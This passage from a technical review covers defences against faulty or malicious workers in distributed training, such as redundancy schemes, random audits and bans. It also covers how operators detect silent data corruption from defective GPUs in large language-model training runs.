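The smaller corrupted shares led to better models under the *A Little Is Enough* attack. On CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, three or five of them faulty, and five copies, ByzShield's accuracy was on average at least 20% higher than DETOX's or that of a median without copies. Training with ByzShield took 10.8 hours, compared with 4 for DETOX and 3.1 for the median. With 15 workers, two or four of them faulty, Aspis had an advantage of at least 35%. Copying was less useful against reversed gradients. With 9 of 25 workers faulty, DETOX did no better than guessing, and MultiKrum without copies beat ByzShield.

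Aspis doesn't scale well, because the number of trios grows quickly with the number of workers. A batch needs at least 455 samples for 15 workers and 161,700 for 100. Konstantinidis and colleagues therefore designed Aspis+, which needs only 35 pieces for 15 workers. Any two workers share exactly one piece, and the server reshuffles the assignments every round so that a faulty worker soon contradicts many others. The server counts these contradictions over windows of 15 rounds.

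In tests where a new random set of workers became faulty every 50 rounds, Aspis+ detected all of them within about five rounds. Under the *A Little Is Enough* attack, with 2 of 15 workers faulty, its accuracy was at least 15% higher than that of the other methods. But counting contradictions again requires the same workers to stay faulty for a while. If the faults moved to different workers every two or three rounds, honest workers would also be contradicted by many different partners, and the server would go back to depending mainly on its votes and the median.

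### More copies only when answers disagree

It takes fewer copies to detect an error than to correct one. If at most 10 workers are faulty, any 11 copies include at least one from an honest worker, so the answer must be right when all 11 agree. If they disagree, the server can request more copies until it knows the correct answer and which workers were wrong.

*Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* builds two schemes on this idea. One checks every round and adds copies only after it detects a fault. It needs the additional copies in at most ten rounds if the same ten workers stay faulty and the server excludes each one it identifies, but it may need them in every round if the faults keep moving to new workers.

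The other scheme checks gradients only in randomly chosen rounds. If it uses 11 copies of each gradient in one round out of ten and one copy in the rest, the average is two copies per gradient. Wrong gradients can still reach the model in the unchecked rounds, so the operator must balance the computation saved against slower convergence.

### Random audits and permanent bans

Audits take even less computation, because they recompute individual gradients instead of whole rounds. Suppose a trustworthy auditor has a 5% chance of checking each worker in each round, and workers can't predict the checks. A worker that is faulty in k rounds escapes detection with probability 0.95ᵏ. This probability is 0.36 for 20 faulty rounds and 0.05 for 60. On average, the auditor catches a worker on its 20th faulty gradient.

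The auditor's chance of catching a worker depends only on the number of faulty rounds, not on when they occur or how large the errors are. In the earlier example, a worker shifts its gradients by 0.3σ in one round out of ten. Its running total takes about 10,000 rounds to set off an alarm, whereas the auditor catches it after about 200 on average.

An exact mismatch proves that the worker's answer is wrong, so the server can ban the worker with no risk of banning it just for drawing an unusual sample. The ban also limits the total damage. If ten workers take turns being faulty, they send about 200 faulty gradients in total before the server has banned them all, regardless of how they arrange their turns. In the bound for training with biased gradients, the damage depends on the average squared bias over all T rounds. If 200 rounds have a squared bias of 0.025 and the rest have none, that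 average is 0.0005 after 10,000 rounds and keeps shrinking, whereas a permanent bias would keep it at 0.025.

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, use audits in open collaborations, where volunteers train a model together without a trusted server or auditor. Each round has these steps:

1. A public random seed determines each worker's data sample, so anyone can repeat the calculation.
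2. Each worker publishes a hash of its gradient, a short code that commits it to that exact vector.
3. The workers combine their gradients using centred clipping, with each worker responsible for one part of the vector.
4. They jointly generate a random number that selects some workers as validators and decides whom each one checks.
5. Each validator repeats the other worker's calculation instead of computing a gradient of its own for the next round. If the result doesn't match the published hash, it accuses that worker.
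6. Everyone else repeats the disputed calculation and bans whichever of the two was wrong.

A validator that makes a false accusation therefore has to leave. A faulty validator can approve another faulty worker's gradient, but it can't choose whom to check. With 16 workers, 7 of them faulty, and one validator per round, an honest validator checks any given faulty worker with probability 9/16 × 1/15, or about 4%. If all seven attack in every round, removing them takes about 37 rounds on average.

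Leaving out constants, the number of rounds needed to bring the gradient's norm down to ε is of order

1/ε² + σ²/(nε⁴) + n²δσ²/(mε²),

where n is the number of workers and m is the number of validators. Only the last term comes from the faulty workers, and it becomes negligible compared with the middle one as ε shrinks. For worker momentum, the corresponding term is δσ²/ε⁴, which never becomes negligible in this way. The proof assumes a fixed set of attackers but allows any number of them to attack in a given round, so they gain nothing by taking turns.

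Gorbunov and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 7 of 16 workers faulty. The attacks began at round 1,000, and the system usually banned all seven within 150 rounds. With strong clipping, one validator was enough for training to recover from every attack except *A Little Is Enough*, which required two validators, or an eighth of the total computation. When the faulty workers attacked only every tenth round, they stayed in training about ten times as long but did less harm at any one time, and one validator was enough.

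The researchers also trained ALBERT-large, a language model that is small by current standards, with 31 of 64 workers faulty and four validators. The system banned all 31 within 100 to 150 rounds, and the loss returned to its normal path after about 150. They ran the test only once for each of two attacks, random directions and reversed gradients. They left *A Little Is Enough*, the hardest attack in the image tests, out of the language-model tests because attackers had difficulty coordinating it efficiently across real machines.

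### New identities

Bans limit the damage per identity, so an attacker who can rejoin under a new name can continue indefinitely. With 5% audits, each new identity can send another 20 faulty gradients on average.

To make new identities harder to create, Gorbunov and colleagues require a newcomer to compute gradients and pass a set number of random checks before its gradients can affect the model. A single missing or wrong gradient leads to a ban. An attacker who splits one computer evenly between two identities can compute only half of each one's gradients. Each identity then has about a 0.1% chance of passing ten checks, so the attacker does better by running one identity honestly.

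This slows the attack but doesn't stop it. At a 5% audit rate, passing 50 checks takes about 1,000 rounds. An attacker that then sends 20 faulty gradients before being caught has cheated in about 2% of its rounds, and it can repeat the cycle for as long as training lasts. Gorbunov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't permanently remove such attackers. Their entry rule is a practical measure with no convergence proof, and it requires the attackers' share of total computing power to be at least a small margin below half.

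### When repeating a calculation isn't enough

Two honest workers can return slightly different numbers for the same computation. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips or software can add the same numbers in different orders. Even the smallest difference changes a hash, so an exact comparison could get an honest worker banned.

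In their tests, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy made sure that honest workers returned exactly the same gradient. Where exact agreement isn't possible, they suggest grouping nearly equal gradients. This tolerance lets attackers change the gradient undetected, but usually by far less than sampling noise would allow. If the server allows a difference of 0.000001 in each of a million entries, an attacker can add a shift with a norm of at most 0.001, compared with a norm of 0.5 for the true gradient late in training in the earlier example.

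Repeating a calculation also requires access to its data. Gorbunov and colleagues assume that every worker can use the whole training set, and Konstantinidis and colleagues say that their methods don't apply to federated learning, where the data stay private. Even with shared data, the check can detect only errors in the calculation. If someone has poisoned the training samples, honest workers will compute the same harmful gradient from them, so the check will miss it.

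Permanent bans also work poorly against temporary faults. Suppose each of 1,000 workers has a 1% chance of a random error in any round, and an auditor checks 5% of gradients. Each worker then has a 0.05% chance of being banned in each round. Half the workers would be banned after about 1,400 rounds, and only about seven would remain after 10,000, even though about 99% of the gradients workers sent were correct.

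If the server discards the wrong gradients without banning anyone, it keeps its workers but catches only 5% of the errors, and the total damage no longer has a limit. A majority vote corrects errors in the current round without removing anyone, but it needs at least three copies of every gradient. Three copies protect better against broken machines than against attackers, because two faulty workers outvote an honest one only if they return exactly the same wrong vector, which attackers can coordinate to do.

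## Hardware faults that come and go in large training runs

In a data centre whose operator controls every machine, a wrong gradient is more likely to come from a defective chip than from an attacker. If the chip crashes or reports an error, the operator knows which machine to fix. In silent data corruption, the chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, and training continues with the wrong number.

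### Defects that show only sometimes

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces lasting defects to flaws that factory tests miss, weak spots that fail early in use, and wear. Some of these defects make part of a circuit slightly slow. The chip still computes correctly most of the time, but it can fail when a calculation uses the slow part at an unfavourable voltage or temperature.

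In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a defective GPU at ByteDance. They trained a small model on it 50 times, and only one run had a different loss. The fault was in matrix multiplication and appeared only for some ranges of input values. In one calculation the correct result was about −9 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

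Such faults are rare for any one GPU but common in a large run. Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, which is about one every eight days for a run on 10,000 GPUs. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini, and Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that hardware failed every 2.78 hours in Meta's run, so silent corruption caused a little over 1% of the failures that Meta noticed.

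### One wrong number, step by step

Large models often train in bfloat16, which stores each number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's size), and seven for the digits. Flipping the lowest digit bit changes a number by less than 1%, but flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides it by 2, 4, 16, 256 or much more. One such flip turns 0.001 into 0.256, and another turns it into about 3 × 10³⁵.

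A wrong number can then affect training as follows:

1. In the forward pass, the model turns its input into a prediction, layer by layer. A wrong value in one layer feeds into all later layers and changes the loss, although some layers rescale their inputs and shrink the error.
2. In the backward pass, the GPU works back from the loss to the gradient, reusing values from the forward pass. A forward error can therefore change the gradients of many parameters. An error in the backward pass enters the gradient directly.
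3. The workers average their gradients. With 1,000 workers, averaging reduces an error of 0.256 to about 0.0003, but it only reduces 3 × 10³⁵ to 3 × 10³².
4. Most large runs then clip the gradient, shortening it to a fixed length if it is longer. If that length is 1 and the averaged gradient contains an error of 1,000, clipping also divides every correct entry by about 1,000. Almost all the workers' useful computation in that round is lost.

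Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that still larger errors can cause clipping to zero out the whole gradient. The square of 3 × 10³² is too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed norm becomes infinite, and clipping divides the gradient by that norm. The model then moves only in the direction of its momentum from earlier rounds. Without clipping, training can stop, because the AdamW optimizer divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its past gradients, and that measure becomes infinite.

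The harm an error does depends heavily on where it starts. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the final gradients of the parameters did little harm, while errors in the forward pass or in the gradients passed between layers often crashed the run. The earlier errors may do more harm because they spread to many parameters before the gradients are averaged across GPUs. Tyagi and colleagues suggest instead that averaging dilutes only errors in the final gradients. This is less likely, because when each GPU holds a full copy of the model, all its errors reach the other GPUs through the averaged gradient, so averaging dilutes them all.

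### Small errors and normal-looking losses

Ma and colleagues studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy machine and ran identical training on both, so any difference had to come from the defect. After every step, they copied the healthy machine's parameters to the defective one to stop errors from building up. The gradient error never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's norm on the worst machine, and it stayed below 2% on 12 of the 15. The errors also shrank as the gradients shrank.

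When the parameters were no longer copied, the loss still looked almost identical on both machines, but the parameters drifted apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps and then drifted about as fast as the others. Most machines drifted at similar rates, although some made errors far more often. This suggests the drift mainly reflects how sensitive training is to any small change. Models trained further on the defective machines usually disagreed with the healthy machine's model no more than a model trained on the same data in a different order did.

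The one serious exception was a machine where the loss jumped near the end of training on a set of reading questions, and the model's accuracy was 0% instead of 91%. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study on real defective hardware, also found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

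These measurements may understate the problem, because checking a machine slows it down and can make its defect appear less often. One machine rarely made errors when Ma and colleagues compared its results within each step, but it made errors in every step when they compared only the final gradients.

Tyagi and colleagues studied many more cases by simulating defects. They collected over 6,000 error patterns from a detailed simulation of Nvidia's H100 GPU and used them in 7,664 full training runs of two small GPT-2 language models. In each run, one of 16 GPUs was defective, and the defect appeared in a fixed share of rounds. The table gives the results for the smaller model in three number formats.

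| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

FP8 produced the fewest silently damaged models but by far the most crashes, which at least alert the operator. Defects that appeared in 1% of rounds or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity in any format. Even when the defect appeared in every round, the median perplexity in FP16 was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but 5% of those runs had a perplexity above 192.

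Some runs had a normal-looking loss but scored lower on two language tests. Tyagi and colleagues attribute part of this "gradual drift" to small, systematic errors in the backward pass that add up over time. If so, these errors are the closest hardware equivalent of a within-variance attack. But drifting parameters don't prove a persistent bias, since Ma and colleagues' results suggest that almost any small error can start such a drift.

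### Repeating the last step

Altenbernd and colleagues tested whether a run can recover by repeating a suspicious step. They trained LLaMA language models on a single GPU and flipped bits during matrix multiplication. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect in their first tests.

The damage depended heavily on how often faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 both without faults and with a fault in one step in 1,000. It rose to 4.33 with a fault in one step in 100, 4.77 with one in ten, and 7.38 with a fault in every step.

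The detector looks for sudden changes in the size of the parameter update and becomes more sensitive when the gradient's norm also jumps. When it raises an alarm, the GPU repeats the step. The table shows the loss after 10,000 steps, with faults starting about once every 100 steps and lasting one to five steps.

| Model size | No faults | Faults | Faults, with suspicious steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
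| 60 million parameters | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Detection slowed training by about 1%. Without it, each fault set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps. But the researchers switched the faults off while repeating a step, so the repeated step was always correct. A defective GPU could make the same mistake again. Repeating the step on a different GPU would avoid this.

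*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied which errors do lasting damage. Language models use attention to decide how much each word should draw on the others, by comparing lists of numbers called queries and keys. Errors in queries and keys changed the loss only slightly at first but left the largest differences at the end of training. Errors in several other parts of the forward pass caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded. Attention converts its comparisons into weights that add up to 1, so a wrong query can't produce a huge output. Instead, it makes the model draw on the wrong words, and training then updates the parameters based on that mistake without any obvious warning sign.

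TrainSDC therefore computes queries and keys twice and compares the results. For other forward errors, it checks whether the size of a layer's output has changed much more on one GPU than on the rest.

TrainSDC multiplies all gradients by 2¹⁵ in the backward pass and undoes this before the update. The scaling changes the effect of a flipped bit. For a gradient of about one millionth, flipping one particular exponent bit would normally multiply the value by 65,536, but after scaling, the same flip divides it by 65,536, which does much less harm.

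Xia and colleagues injected 813 faults over about 800 steps of training. When each fault corrupted ten values, the final loss of a one-billion-parameter Llama model rose by 0.017 without protection and didn't measurably change with protection. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, unprotected training collapsed, while protection kept the final loss within 0.001 of normal. The protection slowed training by 1.65% for this model and 6.76% for a smaller one.

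TrainSDC can still miss most errors. In a separate test with ten wrong values per fault, its check on output sizes caught only 17 of 48 faults in the Llama model and 7 of 48 in the other. It raised no false alarms in 200 fault-free steps of either model. Most of the protection against these small faults came from gradient scaling, which reduces the damage without detecting the faults.

Xia and colleagues also tested only brief faults, which disappear when the GPU repeats the calculation. A lasting defect could corrupt both copies of a query in the same way, and the comparison would then miss it.

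### How much of the theory of attacks applies

The gradients from Ma and colleagues' machines would pass the robust aggregation rules described earlier. In the example with a million entries, an error of 5% of an honest gradient's norm is only 0.5, while two honest gradients are about 14 apart, so no comparison between workers with different data would detect it.

An error of this size also does little harm if it affects only one worker. With 100 workers, it moves the average by 0.005, which is 1% of the true gradient's norm late in training. An attacker would need to shift many workers' gradients the same way to do serious damage, and errors from defective chips aren't coordinated. In a normal run, a robust rule could therefore reduce accuracy more than these small errors do. It would be more useful against a value like 3 × 10³⁵, which a median discards just as it discarded −29.4.

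Chip errors can follow patterns. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates and found wrong values that clustered among threads running together. Lei and colleagues found a similar pattern on a real GPU, where one faulty unit produced wrong values at regular intervals across a matrix.

A fixed pattern of errors on a chip may not bias the model in a fixed direction, because the faulty unit handles different layers and data during training, so its errors may change sign and partly cancel. But some systems always assign the same part of a calculation to the same unit, which could repeatedly corrupt the same parameters. The 5.1% reported by Ma and colleagues is the size of an error without its direction, so it can't be used to tell how much the errors cancel.

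Their finding that the errors shrank along with the gradients is more encouraging. If a chip's error is always a small fraction of the gradient, it slows training but doesn't leave the permanent error that a constant bias does. However, this evidence comes from runs of only a few thousand steps.

The main difference from the impossibility result is that the same GPUs keep causing the faults. Lei and colleagues detected 18 incidents, all from 13 GPUs, and could reproduce the errors on each GPU. Errors on the same GPU recurred seconds to days apart. Excluding the defective machine therefore solves the problem, even though its errors are intermittent.

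Repeating calculations is a far better way to find an intermittent hardware fault than keeping a record of gradients. If a GPU shifts its gradients by 5% of the noise in 1% of rounds, always in the same direction, its running total would take about 36 million rounds to reach three standard deviations.

Some faults leave no faulty machine to exclude. Cosmic rays, for example, can flip a bit in a healthy chip once, and the next such error will probably affect a different machine. Excluding the first machine would be a mistake, but repeating the affected step would repair the damage. Lei and colleagues found no faults of this kind among 18 incidents, but with so small a sample, such faults could still account for up to about 15% of incidents.

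### Finding one defective GPU among thousands

Operators start with stress tests. Ma and colleagues describe a cloud provider that tests each new machine's processors and connections, then runs a short training job and compares the result with a known correct answer. It tests machines again when customers return them. Some of the 15 defective machines had passed the first tests and failed only after use in training.

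When faults are rare, passing a test is weak evidence that a GPU is healthy. If the GPU that showed a different loss in one of 50 runs keeps failing at that rate, it would take about 150 test runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault again. A test with different input values might never trigger it.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, report on another ByteDance system, SDCHunter, which searches for the defective GPU after a crash or an odd change in the loss. It works like this:

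1. It divides the workers into two halves, and both repeat the same recent training steps on the same data.
2. It compares short codes computed from the numbers that pass between parts of the model. Healthy workers produce exactly the same codes.
3. If the codes differ, it removes the suspect group and restarts training on the remaining machines. If it can't tell which half is wrong, it adds a third copy on spare machines.
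4. It then repeats the faulty step on the suspect group, comparing every layer until it finds the GPU that produced the first wrong number.

This works only if healthy GPUs return identical results, so the system fixes the order of every addition. Zheng and colleagues found that fixing the order changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. Training can resume within an hour of an alarm. Identifying the faulty GPU takes up to another hour but doesn't delay the run.

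ByteDance's earlier system, ByteRobust, also repeats training steps but searches differently. According to Lei and colleagues, it groups the machines in two ways, like the rows and columns of a grid, and looks for the machine in both a failing row and a failing column. With 100 machines in a ten-by-ten grid, testing 20 groups is enough. However, the fault has to appear in both the row test and the column test. If it appears in 10% of tests, a single search succeeds only 1% of the time.

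SDCHunter starts only when something looks wrong, whereas Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, checks calculations throughout training. One of its checks adds up the entries of a matrix product in two ways. Suppose the GPU multiplies the row (2, 3) by a matrix with rows (1, 4) and (5, 6). The result is (17, 26), which adds up to 43. The matrix's rows add up to 5 and 11, and 2 × 5 + 3 × 11 is also 43. If the two totals differ, the GPU has made a mistake.

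Rounding makes the totals differ slightly even on healthy GPUs. Ma and colleagues had tried checks that compare these totals and found them unreliable. AEGIS adds up the results in 32-bit precision, before the GPU rounds them to 16 bits. When the check used the rounded results instead, an error had to be about 10,000 times larger for the check to catch it as reliably. If a total still looks suspicious, the GPU repeats the calculation when it would otherwise be idle, and AEGIS reports a fault only if the results don't match exactly.

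Another check uses work that training already repeats. To save memory, GPUs often discard values from the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. AEGIS compares the two versions, which revealed 12 of the 18 incidents. In production, all the checks together slowed training by 0.86%.

Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure such as an invalid loss. A system that relies on such failures to detect faults could have missed the other 15.

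The table compares how many defective GPUs each method found.

| Method | GPUs tested | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's diagnostic test (Lei and colleagues) | 8 that had passed earlier screening | 25% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools (Zheng and colleagues) | Confirmed defects in production | 30% |
| Watching the loss and gradient norm (Zheng and colleagues) | Confirmed defects in production | 25% |
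| SDCHunter | Confirmed defects in production | 100% |
| SDCHunter | Simulated faults | 91% |
| AEGIS | The same 8 screened GPUs | 100% |

Lei and colleagues also cite a figure of about 70% for vendor tests from the earlier ByteDance system. They attribute their lower figure to screening that had already removed the GPUs easiest to catch.

SDCHunter's 100% counts only confirmed defects, so it leaves out any GPU whose fault nobody found. The 91% for simulated faults is more informative. AEGIS's test was also easier in one respect, since its eight GPUs had already shown silent corruption. In production, other checks found one defective GPU that AEGIS had missed. The fault appeared in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't monitor.

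AEGIS checks for faults by repeating calculations on the same GPU. This works when faults are inconsistent, as all the faults in its study were. But Zheng and colleagues found some GPUs that made an error every time they repeated the same work. For those GPUs, it is safer to compare results with another GPU.

### Removing machines and letting them back

Excluding defective GPUs worked well in ByteDance's training runs. AEGIS detected 13 incidents in the first half of its deployment and five in the second, after operators had removed many of them. A few GPUs caused all the detected faults, so the earlier example of a blacklist that removes almost every worker doesn't apply here.

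Operators still have to keep checking for defects, because GPUs wear out. In Zheng and colleagues' data, 25% of defects appeared in tests before deployment, but about 40% appeared around a year after deployment. The set of faulty machines therefore changes during long use, but over months rather than from one round to the next.

Neither ByteDance team gives a rate of wrongly removed GPUs. The closest figures come from AEGIS's early warnings, which flag a GPU when its totals differ unusually from those of other GPUs doing the same work. Of 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Six came from one GPU with a fault that offline tests never reproduced, and three came from different GPUs at the start of training, when unusual values are common. An operator who removed a GPU after every warning would probably have removed a few healthy ones.

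An exact mismatch is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't always mean the hardware is defective. AEGIS once raised an alarm because a software bug had overwritten part of the memory, a problem that replacing the GPU wouldn't have fixed.

A machine that passes a new test may still be unsafe to readmit. Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU with a known memory fault, and it then passed every offline test, but the corruption returned a month later. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study repairs defective machines before returning them to service, so it doesn't have to ban them permanently or readmit them only because they have worked correctly in recent runs.
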